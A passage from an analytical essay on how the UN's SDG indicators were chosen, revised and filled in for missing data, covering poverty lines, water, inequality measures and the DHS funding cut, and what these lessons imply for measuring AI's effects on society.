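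The growth of Tier I is better evidence of progress, because an indicator can't reach that tier unless countries produce data for it. The number of Tier I indicators has almost doubled since adoption, from 83 to 165. Even so, an indicator can qualify when nearly half the countries in a region publish no data for it. The IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026) warns that the data available in a particular country may not match the global tier. The tiers also don't measure how well an indicator captures its target. The 2020 review kept tourism's share of GDP because the indicator had a method, regardless of how well it measured sustainability.

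### Major achievement or politics in disguise

The 2026 review, *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring*, concludes that the framework was "on balance, a major achievement". A task team of 26 experts prepared the review. Many of them had helped to build the system, and one of the team's two leaders was a former co-chair of the IAEG-SDGs. The team recommends keeping the system but simplifying it, with fewer indicators, and giving statisticians a formal role when governments write the next set of targets. A second phase, on how individual countries and regions have used the indicators, is due in 2027.

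People who built a system have reasons to judge it generously, but the review is frank in places. It admits to the political instructions and the lobbying, and also that cost was not necessarily a factor in choosing the indicators. Early estimates put the cost of monitoring at between $1 billion and $3 billion a year, and most of the extra money that countries and agencies had expected never arrived. These admissions are more convincing than the overall verdict because they reflect badly on the people who made them.

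Other writers focus on the politics. Kapto (2019), in *Layers of Politics and Power Struggles in the SDG Indicators Process*, argues that the politics of the original negotiations inevitably spilled over into the technical work. Fukuda‐Parr and McNeill (2019), in *Knowledge and Politics in Setting and Measuring the SDGs*, introduce case studies on the same theme. They find that open negotiations helped produce more ambitious goals, but that many goals lost some of this ambition when the targets and indicators were chosen.

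The case studies cover inequality, sustainable agriculture, access to justice, education and the environment. According to a summary by FES (2019), a German political foundation, people in some of these cases used the choice of indicator to change what a goal meant. In agriculture, supporters of industrial farming and of ecological methods both claimed the word "sustainable". The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found wording for the indicator that both sides could accept, which hid the disagreement without resolving it.

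There may be many possible indicators for a goal even when nobody disputes the goal itself. Desai (2018) took part in two days of consultations on security and justice, where everyone seemed to agree that the subject belonged in the SDGs. The participants considered dozens of indicators, including the number of police per 100,000 people. More police could make a neighbourhood safer or more frightening, depending on how they behave, so choosing that indicator would mean taking a view on what security is.

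MacFeely goes further and argues that the indicators define the SDGs as well as measuring them. One target calls for a reduction in "illicit" financial flows. Governments had left open whether this includes profits that companies shift to low-tax countries, which is often legal, so statisticians had to decide. Including those profits would make the target partly about corporate tax instead of mostly about crime.

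These criticisms are compatible with the review's verdict, because a system can be an impressive piece of statistical work and still depend on contested choices. The critics also include insiders, since Kapto worked for the UN Development Programme and MacFeely later served on the review's task team. Nobody has established how often politics changed the outcome. The case studies show that it happened, but they deal with contested subjects, and the choice of an indicator for child mortality, for example, may have been much less political.

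### Who would choose the measures for AI

Negotiations over AI may soon begin on a similar timetable. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to start work on a shared framework for managing the risks of AI. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wants governments to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

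A framework for risks is narrower than a measure of whether AI benefits society, because a model could pass every safety test and still do nothing for the poor. It is not clear who would choose the measures for either one. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*, could not easily do it because it is not allowed to prescribe policy.

Governments could form a country-led group for AI like the IAEG-SDGs. But the IAEG-SDGs could draw on staff in national statistical offices who were already used to working with international standards, and AI has no equivalent profession. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Representatives from many of these countries would need to rely on outside experts, and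 much of the expertise is inside the companies that build the models.

The agencies had a similar advantage over the national offices in 2015. They were officially observers, but they developed most of the methods, and some lobbied for their own indicators. AI companies in the same position would have an even greater advantage in knowledge and far more money at stake. Excluding them would probably produce measures that nobody could calculate. It would be better to let them advise on what is feasible but not vote on what to measure, and to publish every proposed change to an indicator with the name of whoever asked for it. Such a record might have helped the SDG process, since the public account of the lobbying came a decade later and without names.

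The IAEG-SDGs' advice to involve statisticians early also applies to AI. If diplomats were about to promise that AI will "benefit everyone", a statistician could ask how they would identify a person who had not benefited, and whether the comparison is with life before AI or with life under a different AI policy. These questions are much easier to raise before 193 governments have agreed on the wording.

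But giving measurers too much power is dangerous. The Millennium Development Goals mostly included only targets that already had agreed indicators and solid data, and critics argue that this made them much narrower than the declaration they came from. Under a strict version of that rule, the SDG list might never have included deaths in conflict. Those who measure AI's effects should therefore be able to warn negotiators that a promise is vague or expensive to track, but not to veto it because no method for measuring it exists yet.

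Guterres's deadline is short compared with the time the SDGs took. Diplomats spent about three years on the goals before the statisticians started their nine months of work, and another four years passed before every remaining indicator had a method. The indicators still require maintenance, and in 2025 the group held seven virtual meetings for members and a three-day meeting in Japan with more than 90 participants (United Nations, 2026). For AI, governments would have to agree on both the aims and the measures within a year, and they have barely begun. GDN Online reported that the July dialogue was not intended to produce a treaty.

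Waiting also has drawbacks, since companies will keep releasing models whether or not anyone has agreed on how to judge them. Judging by the SDG process, a reasonable compromise is to publish an incomplete list early, label the measures that are not ready, and set a date by which each must have a method. A risk framework could probably be developed faster than the SDG indicators were because it covers fewer subjects and some tests already exist.

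But the tiers would need to change for AI. An AI benchmark could meet all the conditions for Tier I within weeks, because a developer can run the same test on every new model. A measure of whether chatbots leave people lonelier would need surveys in many countries over several years, and could remain in Tier II for most of that time. Officials who wanted a list full of Tier I measures would then fill it with benchmarks and learn very little about the people who use the models. To prevent this, the top tier should also require evidence that a measure tracks what happens to people.

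## What is lost between a target and its indicator

An indicator can have an agreed method and data from every country and still leave out much of what governments promised. Target 3.6 was to halve deaths and injuries from road accidents by 2020, but its indicator covers only deaths.

Other indicators measure something related to the target instead of the target itself. Under the Millennium Development Goals, countries tracked their total carbon dioxide emissions as well as emissions per person and per dollar of GDP. About three years into the SDGs, Social Watch's *SDG indicators* criticized the new list for keeping only emissions per unit of economic output. By that measure, a country that doubled its output while emitting 50% more would show a 25% improvement. The 2020 review of the framework added total greenhouse gas emissions under the climate goal. An indicator can also replace the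 aim altogether, as when tourism's share of GDP became the only measure of sustainable tourism.

Part of the problem is that most targets don't state a level to reach. About 30% do, according to a 2020 paper by Gennari and D'Orazio that the IAEG-SDGs cites. Target 3.1, for example, calls for fewer than 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births. Target 16.5 is to "substantially reduce" corruption and bribery, so somebody has to decide how much is substantial. Statisticians may not want to make that decision. Statistics Canada says in *Progress Measurement for Canada’s Sustainable Development Goals* that it does not create a target where none exists, because it has to stay politically neutral. Others use their own methods, so the UN, SDSN and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, can reach different verdicts on the same goal.

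Many targets also bundle several aims together, and choosing an indicator then means choosing which of them to count.

### Learning

Target 4.1 is for every child to have "free, equitable and quality" schooling that leads to useful learning. The Millennium goals had measured education mainly by enrolment, the share of pupils who reached the last grade of primary school, and literacy among young people. Enrolment shows that a child is registered, but the child may be in a class of 90 with a teacher who is often away.

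Indicator 4.1.1, which measures proficiency in reading and mathematics, is much closer to the promise. But Social Watch points out that the statisticians dropped the enrolment measure before its replacement was ready. At the end of 2017, the early-grade part of 4.1.1 still had no agreed method, and too few countries had data for the other two parts.

Even with full data, indicator 4.1.1 would omit much of its target. It covers only two subjects and stops at the end of lower secondary school, although the target covers all of secondary education. A separate indicator now tracks completion. The target also calls for schooling to be free, but neither indicator records whether families have to pay fees.

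The 2025 review moved a neighbouring indicator in the opposite direction. Target 4.6 covers literacy and numeracy among young people and adults, and its indicator was the share who reached a fixed level of proficiency in each. Few countries had the data. Singapore's statistics department proposed a replacement, and the indicator is now the youth and adult literacy rate, which is close to the old Millennium measure. More countries can report it, but it leaves out numeracy. That may be a reasonable trade, since a measure is of little use if hardly any country can produce it. Still, someone who reads only the new indicator would not know that governments had also promised to improve numeracy.

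### Water

Target 6.1 is universal and equitable access to safe and affordable drinking water. The Millennium goals counted people who used an "improved" source, such as a piped supply, a borehole or a protected well, whose construction should keep out contamination. The SDG indicator counts people with "safely managed" water, which comes from an improved source that is at home, provides water when people need it and is free of contamination.

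A woman who walks half an hour to a borehole has "improved" water but not "safely managed" water. The UN's final report on the Millennium Development Goals estimated that 91% of the world's population used improved sources in 2015. For the same year, the first SDG baseline from the World Health Organization and UNICEF, which compile the figures, estimated that 71% used safely managed water. The difference is roughly 1.5 billion people, and it comes almost entirely from the change in definition.

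The newer definition is better, but it does not cover price, even though the target includes the word "affordable". Researchers at Northwestern University proposed an additional indicator in 2024, arguing that the current one does not adequately show whether people have the water they need. According to the United Nations' *List of 2025 Comprehensive Review proposals*, the IAEG-SDGs rejected it because the group was unsure about the data, worried about the burden on countries, and did not know whether they could run the survey as proposed.

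### Inequality

Goal 10 is to reduce inequality within and among countries. Its first target is for the incomes of the poorest 40% of a country's population to grow faster than the national average, and the indicator compares those two growth rates. The indicator fits the target almost perfectly, and the loss here happened earlier, when negotiators turned the goal into a target.

Economists more often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which takes in all income levels, or the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the richest 10% by the share of the poorest 40%:

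$$P = \frac{S_{\text{top }10}}{S_{\text{bottom }40}}$$

The Palma ratio falls only if the incomes of the poorest 40% grow faster than those of the richest 10%, but a country meets the SDG target if the incomes of the poorest 40% grow faster than the national average. Suppose the poorest 40% of a country receive 15% of its income, the richest 10% receive 35%, and everyone else the remaining 50%. For ten years, incomes grow by 3% a year for the poorest group, 4% for the richest and 1% for the middle. The income of the poorest group rises by 34% in total, compared with a national average of 27%, so the country meets the target. But the share of the richest 10% has risen from 35% to 41%, and the Palma ratio from 2.3 to 2.6.

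Something like this seems to be happening in real countries. The poorest 40% outpaced the average in 58% of the 112 countries with comparable data between 2015 and 2025, according to UN figures on the website SDG Action. Yet Development Finance International, a research and advisory group, finds that only 12% of countries have made progress on the Palma ratio since 2015. The gap is large, but its size is uncertain because the two figures may cover different countries and years.

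Fukuda-Parr (2019), in *Keeping Out Extreme Inequality from the SDG Agenda*, argues that this was strategic. Negotiators disagreed over whether the goal should be about including the poor or limiting extreme inequality. Choosing the growth measure settled the matter in favour of inclusion, on what looked like technical grounds. In their introduction to the same set of case studies, Fukuda-Parr and McNeill accept that goals sometimes lost ambition because a suitable indicator was hard to define. That excuse is weak here, because the Gini coefficient already had an established method and plenty of data. A better defence of the target is that growth at the bottom matters more to poor people than what happens at the top. Many people would agree, but promoting that growth is a different aim from reducing inequality.

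Oxfam tried to fix this in the 2025 review by proposing the Gini coefficient and the Palma ratio for target 10.1. The IAEG-SDGs rejected the Gini coefficient, partly because the target is specifically about the bottom 40%. The Palma ratio went to public consultation but is not among the final changes. The group was probably right under its own rules, since its job was to measure the target as governments had written it.

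### When the definition changes

Improving a definition creates a different problem, because the figures before and after the change no longer measure the same thing. The best-known case is target 1.1, which is to eradicate extreme poverty, "currently measured as people living on less than $1.25 a day". The word "currently" left room for the line to change. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised it from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, and the estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, although none of the additional 125 million people had become poorer.

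The Bank sets the line at the median of low-income countries' own poverty lines, after converting them into a common currency that accounts for differences in prices. In 2025 it had lines from 23 countries. The median was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

Inflation explains only part of the increase. Several poor countries had adopted better household surveys, which recorded more of what people consume, and had raised their national lines accordingly. Better surveys and new price data also showed that the world's poorest had more to live on than statisticians had thought. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separates the effect of the new data from the effect of the higher line. The old data and the old line gave an estimate of about 690 million extremely poor people in 2024. The new data would have lowered it to about 540 million if the line had been raised only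 for inflation, to $2.38. With the line at $3.00, the estimate rose to 817 million instead.

The World Bank emphasises that its method for setting the poverty line has not changed, while Our World in Data says the goalposts have shifted. Both are correct. An income at the line now buys more than it did, so the target of eradicating extreme poverty has become harder to reach.

| | Old basis ($2.15 line) | New basis ($3.00 line) |
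|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty, 2022 | 713 million | 838 million |
| Poverty rate in sub-Saharan Africa, 2022 | 37.0% | 45.5% |
| Poverty rate in South Asia, 2022 | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| People who escaped extreme poverty, 1990–2022 | 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion |

The last row of the table shows that the figures for past years changed too. When the Bank adopts new price data, it recalculates every earlier year on the new basis, a practice known as back-casting. The rate for 1990 rose by 6 percentage points and the rate for 2022 by only 1.5, so progress since 1990 now looks faster.

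Back-casting keeps readers from mistaking a change of basis for a change in poverty. On the new basis, the World Bank expects extreme poverty to fall from 10.5% of the world's population in 2022 to 9.9% in 2025. The old figure for 2022 was about 9%, so someone who compared it with the new figure for 2025 would wrongly conclude that poverty had risen.

Recalculating is fairly easy when only the poverty line moves, because statisticians can apply any line to the consumption data from existing surveys. India was harder because the survey had changed. The Bank's earlier estimates used households' reports of what they had consumed over the previous 30 days. The new survey uses the last 7 days for perishable goods, the last 365 days for a few infrequent purchases, and 30 days for everything else, which produces higher consumption totals. The 2011–12 survey had used both methods, so the Bank could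 start a comparable series from that year, in which extreme poverty fell from 16.2% in 2011–12 to 2.3% in 2022–23. It adjusted the estimates from before 2011 and withdrew those for 2015–16 to 2021–22, which it could not make comparable.

The Bank also publishes estimates on the 2017 price basis alongside the new ones, so researchers can check whether a finding depends on the revision. A government can also quote whichever series makes it look better, but this is easier to catch when both are public.

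### The rules for revising the framework

The SDG framework limits breaks like these by changing slowly. The General Assembly's resolution allows small refinements every year and two comprehensive reviews, in 2020 and 2025. The United Nations' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2024) sets out strict rules for the second review. The number of indicators was to stay about the same, and any new indicator needed an agreed method and data for at least 40% of countries and of the population across the regions where it was relevant.

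People and organisations submitted 68 proposals, and the group sent 15 of them to public consultation. It recommended 11 changes (three additions, two replacements and six revisions), according to the United Nations' *2025 Comprehensive Review Process and result* (2025). One addition was the number of people who work in tourism, which the group had rejected five years earlier. Nobody proposed deleting an indicator. The group itself reviewed 32 indicators for which fewer than 30% of countries had data, and kept them all.

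This caution is reasonable because countries had spent years setting up surveys for the existing indicators, and a trend needs at least two points measured in the same way. But the 2025 review was the last, so larger defects will probably remain until the goals expire in 2030. The water indicator will still omit price, and target 10.1 will still have no measure that includes the rich as a separate group.

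### Who counts as using AI

Measures of AI use already vary so much with the question asked that a politician could honestly describe using AI at work as either a minority or a majority practice. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). But Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily.

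The figures differ partly because one counts firms and the other counts people. If nine firms have five employees each and don't use AI, and a tenth has 1,000 employees and does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 96% of the employees work for a firm that does. Employees may also use a chatbot without their manager knowing, so a firm could answer no in good faith. The figures also depend on how much use counts. The 53% includes both someone who asked a chatbot to shorten three emails last year and a programmer who works with AI all day.

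Like companies' own usage figures, these percentages don't measure welfare. One nurse may use AI every day because it saves her an hour of paperwork, and another because her hospital requires it and she has to correct its mistakes. Both count as daily users. If a government set a target that AI should benefit workers and chose daily use as its indicator, it would not be measuring the benefit at all, much as countries that counted enrolment were not measuring learning.

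Rules about sources can also determine what gets measured without anyone noticing. In the 2025 review, Singapore suggested using Gallup's World Poll to measure whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. The IAEG-SDGs refused, in part because the poll is not an official source. An AI framework with the same rule would include the Census figure and exclude Gallup's, so the official adoption rate would be the lower one even if nobody had argued that firms should be counted.

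Better indicators would help, but Goal 10 suggests checking the target first. If governments promise "access to AI for all", even an indicator that matches the target exactly will only count logins. They would do better to name who should benefit and what should improve for them, such as waiting times for patients or reading for pupils. They should then publish each indicator with a plain list of the parts of the promise it omits, which for the water indicator would begin with price.

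### Reviewing measures when the technology keeps changing

A review every five years would be too slow for AI. The IAEG-SDGs agreed on the principles for its 2025 review in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and the Statistical Commission was due to decide on the changes in March 2025. AI developers replaced their leading models several times between those dates. The 40% rule would add further delay, since a measure of some new use of AI could enter the framework only after many countries had started collecting data on it.

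An indicator's meaning can also change while its definition stays the same. One SDG indicator for access to financial services is the number of bank branches and cash machines per 100,000 adults. Belarus objected that banking has gone digital, so fewer branches no longer mean less access. The IAEG-SDGs kept the indicator because people in many developing countries still depend on branches and machines. Both sides had a point, so the same figure can reflect different levels of access in different countries.

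"Uses AI" will probably become outdated as an indicator faster than "has a bank branch nearby". In 2023, using AI mostly meant typing a question and reading the answer. It can now mean handing over a task that used to take a day. Repeating the same survey question every year would show a smooth trend but miss the largest change, which is in what people use AI to do.

The SDG system has a quicker route for some changes. Indicator 9.c.1 measures the share of people covered by a mobile network, "by technology". When the UN's telecommunications agency asked to include 5G, the group treated this as a clarification that could be handled outside the full review. An AI indicator could work the same way, with a fixed question about whether people use AI for their health, work or schooling, and a list of AI system types that statisticians update every year.

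The questions about people's lives should change much less often. Whether a pupil can read or a patient recovered means roughly the same thing whichever AI model is on the market. A sensible AI framework would therefore keep its outcome measures fixed for about a decade and revise its measures of use every year. If a question's wording had to change, statisticians could ask half the sample the old version and half the new one for a year, giving them the kind of overlap that rescued India's series.

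Back-casting will be harder for AI than for poverty. The World Bank can apply a $3.00 line to a survey from 1990 because the survey recorded what households consumed. Researchers can't go back to 2023 to ask people a question they left out, and a company that kept only its totals for "health" and "work" conversations can't sort them again under a better scheme. Companies would need to keep more detailed records, with protection for users' privacy, before anyone knows which categories will matter. Similarly, evaluators can use a new test to compare this year's systems with last year's only if the older ones still run, so developers should keep retired models available for testing.

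## Missing data and modelled estimates

SDG data availability looks excellent or poor depending on the figure used. The UN's database holds almost ten times as many records as it did in 2016. But by 2025, fewer than 30% of countries on average had enough data to show a trend on gender equality, cities, climate action, and peace and justice.

### What "coverage" counts

A record is one figure for one country, year and group. If a country reports unemployment for ten years by sex, four age groups and disability, it adds 160 records to the database, all for a single indicator. The number of records can therefore grow quickly even if no new countries report data.

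The other common figures count indicators or countries, and each sets a different bar.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the database | 330,000 records in 2016, 3.2 million in 2026 | Every figure for any country, year or group |
| Good country coverage | About a third of indicators in 2016, almost 70% in 2026 | Indicators with figures from many countries |
| Sufficient country-level data | About 55% of indicators, from a 2023 paper | Indicators with enough national figures |
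| Any data on gender equality | 57.4% in 2025 | At least one figure, from any year |
| Trend data | Under 30% for Goals 5, 11, 13 and 16 in 2025 | Countries with at least two figures since 2015 |

The 70% figure comes from the UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era*, which gives no threshold for "good". The IAEG-SDGs quotes the 55% figure without defining "sufficient". The two figures may differ partly because they rest on different definitions and partly because the 55% figure is older.

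A trend requires at least two measurements. Suppose that 120 of 200 countries have measured violence against women since 2015, but only 50 have done so twice. Then 60% of countries have data and 25% have a trend. In practice, there is some data on gender equality for 57.4% of what the indicators require, but there are trends for less than 30%.

In the 2026 update, the same four goals have the least trend data. According to the update, fewer than a third of their indicators have sufficient trend data, although the accompanying chart counts countries rather than indicators. Trend data coverage exceeds 80% in some other areas, and in 2025 it was highest for energy.

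The UN can grade progress on 139 of the 169 targets, even with so many trends missing, because a world figure doesn't require a trend from every country. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Note to the reader* (2026), international agencies often adjust national data to make them comparable, and estimate them where they are lacking. A chart can therefore show a smooth world trend for a subject that most governments have measured once or never.

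### Why the figures are missing

Cost is the most obvious cause of missing data. A 2016 assessment cited by the IAEG-SDGs put the cost of producing the Tier I and Tier II indicators in 144 low- and middle-income countries at $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year. The Tier III indicators would have cost extra.

Most of the expected extra money never came, although international support for statistics rose by about half in real terms between 2015 and 2022, from $586 million to $875 million a year, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Funding data and statistics* (2025). The estimated cost is ten times that increase. Governments also pay for statistics themselves, so the difference between the estimated cost and the aid is not the size of the shortfall.

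Poor countries depend much more than others on aid to collect data. Among 246 household surveys planned for 2024 and 2025, over 90% of those in low-income countries relied on outside money, compared with about 20% in middle- and high-income countries. Total development aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. Of the 135 countries carrying out a national statistical plan that year, 59% had full funding for it, compared with 15% of those in sub-Saharan Africa.

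Data can also be missing for reasons other than money. Sometimes nobody runs the survey or keeps the register that would produce the figure. Sometimes the law stops one ministry from sharing its records with another. Some gaps are harmless, such as a landlocked country's missing figures on ocean health.

The IAEG-SDGs reports that some countries may also leave gaps deliberately, limiting data on inequality and subsidies to manage what the public hears about them. It therefore warns against letting countries skip subjects on which they do badly, though it also thinks trying to fill every gap would be a mistake. These recommendations are hard to combine because a government that wants to avoid a subject can always say it had other priorities.

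### Who disappears inside an average

The SDG framework asks countries to break their figures down, where relevant, by income, sex, age, race, ethnicity, migration status, disability and location. This disaggregation is meant to show whether progress is reaching the people governments promised not to leave behind.

Breaking survey results down by group is expensive because the sample for each group is much smaller than the full sample. A simple random survey of 10,000 adults can estimate a share near 50% to within about 1 percentage point. If 3% of those adults have a severe disability, the estimate for them rests on 300 people and has a margin of about 6 points. If those 300 are split evenly among ten regions, each regional estimate rests on 30 people and has a margin of about 18 points. The survey would probably not detect real progress for disabled people in a single region.

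Larger samples still leave out people whom the survey never reaches. Household surveys, for example, tend to miss families that have just fled their homes. Only 29% of the countries that responded to a UN survey had a statistical programme for people displaced within their own borders, compared with more than 70% for young people and for people with disabilities. Statisticians still have no agreed international standard for some groups, including undocumented migrants and national minorities.

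### When one funder left

Much of what the world knows about health in poor countries comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS). Since 1984, the programme has carried out more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries, covering births, deaths, contraception, violence and water, and has released the data for free. The US government, the programme's main funder, ended its support in early 2025.

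Custodian agencies had used DHS data for 39 SDG indicators. Since 2015 the surveys had supplied 70% of the data points on contraceptive use and on experiences of sexual violence, and more than half of those on female genital mutilation. So the cut heavily affected data on gender equality, which were already some of the sparsest.

The surveys also supplied 16% of the data on under-five mortality behind the UN's 2024 population estimates, and 57% for the least developed countries, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* notes that researchers also lost the independent check on official records that the programme gave them.

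Abdel Ghany (2026), in *Written evidence* to a committee of the UK Parliament, reports that the cancellation ended a contract worth about $237 million that was due to run until 2029. It also affected around 60 planned surveys, including some already in progress in 25 countries. For several months researchers could not access data for new projects, and some shared datasets without permission because they feared that the archive would vanish.

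In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave an emergency grant of $39 million, running until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money kept the archive open and paid to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. By May 2026, the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, some of them in countries that had never needed US money. But it no longer trained statisticians in poorer countries or did research on survey methods. A UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

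The worst fears have not come true, but the effect on the SDG figures may still be growing, because a survey missed in 2025 leaves a gap in the data a year or two later, when its results would have appeared. AI can speed up some of the remaining work. ICF, which runs the programme, tested a tool that drafts survey reports and measured 86% accuracy against a Lesotho report excluded from the training data. However, the tool works from survey tables, so people still have to visit households to collect the data.

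### How agencies fill the gaps

When a country has no figure, the custodian agency often calculates one. In the simplest kind of model, a statistician looks at the countries that have measured an outcome $y$, works out how it varies with something that nearly every country records, $x$, and applies the pattern to a country $i$ with a blank:

$$\hat{y}_i = a + b x_i$$

Suppose that, among countries with good records, maternal deaths are lower by 40 per 100,000 births for every additional 10% of births attended by a midwife or doctor. Statisticians can then use the attendance rate to estimate maternal deaths in a country that records attendance but not deaths. Real models also use other variables and any older data the country has, but the estimate still mostly reflects what is typical of similar countries, so it won't capture the effect of unusually good midwives in this one.

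Such figures are common. Development Initiatives' *Is the SDG monitoring framework broken?* (2023) analysed the data for 2019 and found that national data were the main source for only 44% of 194 indicators. Data for the rest included both modelled estimates and national figures that an agency had adjusted.

When Development Initiatives compared Malaysia's published data for 17 health indicators with the global database in 2022, only seven matched. In Malaysia's own data, under-five mortality fell from 8.8 to 6.9 per 1,000 births between 2018 and 2020. In the global database it rose from 8.4 to 8.6, so whether child mortality appeared to be improving or worsening depended on which official source was used.

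National figures can be wrong too. Malaysia reported that 110.2% of its target population had received one childhood vaccine in 2018, which is impossible unless the count of children was too low or clinics had vaccinated people outside the target group. The global database gave 99%. Malaysia's recorded tuberculosis rate fell in 2020, while the World Health Organization's estimate stayed at 92 per 100,000. The recorded rate might have fallen partly because fewer people with symptoms went to a clinic during the pandemic.

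Agencies are supposed to consult countries about these changes. Under the IAEG-SDGs' guidelines, a country has two weeks to respond to a figure, and no reply counts as consent. Two weeks is short for a small office, and a UN study of 38 mostly European countries found that agencies often had out-of-date contact details. Agencies may therefore have counted some countries as consenting when the request never reached them.

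Development Initiatives concludes that the system is broken. It proposes that countries publish their own data on their own websites, with the UN linking to them and calculating world totals for a few core indicators at most. That would end many of the disputes, but it would also make countries harder to compare, and there would be no figures for a government that published nothing. Publishing the national and agency figures side by side, each with a label, seems better. The labels would need improving. For food insecurity in sub-Saharan Africa, Development Initiatives found four kinds of label for a single year, including "country adjusted plus global reporting data".

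### Borrowing a neighbour's score

Imputation means filling a blank with a substitute value, often an average. SDSN needs a value for every goal to calculate its overall score. Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker (2019) examined the index's 2019 edition for the European Commission's research centre in *JRC Statistical Audit of the Sustainable Development Goals Index and Dashboards*. A country could enter the index if it had at least 80% of the data overall, even if it had none for a particular goal.

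Afghanistan had no data for either of the two poverty indicators, so SDSN gave it the average poverty score of its region, which in this index was Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Afghanistan was almost certainly poorer than the regional average, so the missing data probably improved its score.

Wealthy countries had gaps as well. The goal on inequality had only one indicator, and 14 countries had no data for it, including New Zealand, Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. They received regional averages too. Qatar's average could not have included figures from Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman or Saudi Arabia, because those countries had no data either.

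SDSN clearly marked the imputed values in its dataset and explained how it had calculated them. Papadimitriou and colleagues advised it to add indicators for these goals or look for other sources for the affected countries. They also warned that results for these countries may reflect the region more than the country. Readers who see only the ranking cannot tell which countries these are.

### How gaps bias a result

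Gaps do little harm to an average if the missing people resemble the measured ones. Suppose they don't. A survey covers 60% of a population, whose wellbeing rises by 10 points, while that of the other 40% falls by 5. The published result is +10, and the true average is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-5) = +4$$

More generally, if $c$ is the share of people measured, $g_m$ their average change and $g_u$ the average change among everyone else, then

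$$\text{reported change} - \text{true change} = (1 - c)(g_m - g_u)$$

The error here is 0.4 × 15, or 6 points. It depends on the share of people who are missing and on how much they differ from those included, but the survey provides only the share.

Imputation can make matters worse by hiding the problem. If a statistician gives the missing 40% the average of everyone else, reported coverage rises to 100% and the result is still +10. Publishing a range is more honest. If nobody's score could plausibly have changed by more than 20 points, the true average lies between −2 and +14, so the survey cannot rule out a small decline.

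Changes in which countries are missing can also create a false trend. If the poorest countries lose their surveys and richer ones keep theirs, the average of the countries that still report will improve even if conditions are the same in every country. The breakup of the DHS into separate national efforts could have this effect, because richer countries are more likely to continue their surveys.

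### The people missing from AI data

Unlike most SDG data, data on AI use are plentiful and almost immediate, but companies hold them. The IAEG-SDGs warns that unequal access to private data undermines the idea of indicators as a public good. National statistical offices also have limited experience of getting such access, since only half work with the private sector.

Full access to usage data would still leave out everyone who isn't a user. If a call centre introduces an AI system and dismisses a third of its staff, those who remain will use the system every day, and their records might show quick answers and satisfied customers. The dismissed workers generate no records, so if they lose while the remaining staff gain, the usage data will show only the gain.

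Many people affected by AI won't know it. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and a teenager may notice only that his friends call less often. Asking people whether AI has affected them would miss both cases. A survey has to include people whether or not they use AI, and ask about their lives as well as the technology they use.

Modelled estimates would be a poor substitute for measured data. If an agency estimates a country's reading scores from income and school enrolment, the estimate will not change when an AI tutor helps or harms pupils. Someone could then conclude that the tutor had no effect, even though the model could not have detected one.

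An evaluator with results for English and Spanish but none for Hausa could repeat the Afghanistan mistake by filling the blank with an average. The average would probably overstate how well an AI system performs in Hausa, which has little training data. It would be better to leave the blank. The UN Statistics Division warns that AI systems also fill gaps with extrapolated or synthetic figures that look authoritative. Using a chatbot to simulate the opinions of people who haven't been surveyed would be an especially bad way to measure whether chatbots have benefited them.

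### Closing the gaps

The cheapest improvement is probably a survey module, a block of questions added to an existing survey. Statistical offices already ask large samples of people about work, health and schooling. They could also ask what people use AI for and whether their employer, school or clinic uses it, with "don't know" as an accepted answer. The module should be short, because some complex SDG indicators needed long new modules, and many of those indicators still have gaps or rely on proxies.

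The module would also need enough people from small groups. Estimating a share to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 people in a simple random sample, so estimates that precise for each of ten language groups would take about 3,850 interviews, split evenly. An ordinary national sample would include too few speakers of the smaller languages, so the office would have to interview extra people from those groups.

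Surveys are weaker on what people do with AI, because few people remember how many questions they asked a chatbot last month. Company records would help fill this gap. A statistical office could ask respondents for permission to link their survey answers to their usage records, which would show how their AI use relates to outcomes such as how well they sleep or whether they have found work. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, but the office could check this by comparing the two groups' survey answers.

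Privacy is a serious obstacle. A 2023 review of 167 national statistical laws found that 93% had a confidentiality clause, but lawmakers wrote many of them before AI made it easier to identify people by combining datasets. Statistical offices usually protect privacy by withholding results for very small groups, which would hide some of the people the survey was meant to find. Offices could combine several years of answers for these groups, though the results would take longer. They could also let approved researchers work with the detailed records, but only on secure computers.

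None of this works where there is no survey to add questions to. In the poorest countries, money for measuring AI's effects should therefore pay for part of the household survey. The cancelled DHS contract was worth about $47 million a year, though countries and other donors also paid for surveys. AI companies could contribute, but a programme that depended on their goodwill could lose its funding, as the DHS did when it relied on the US government, and its funders would also have a stake in the results. A legal duty to share data, and money from several sources committed for longer than one survey round, would make it harder for any company to end the measurement when it disliked the findings.

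## Combining indicators into one score

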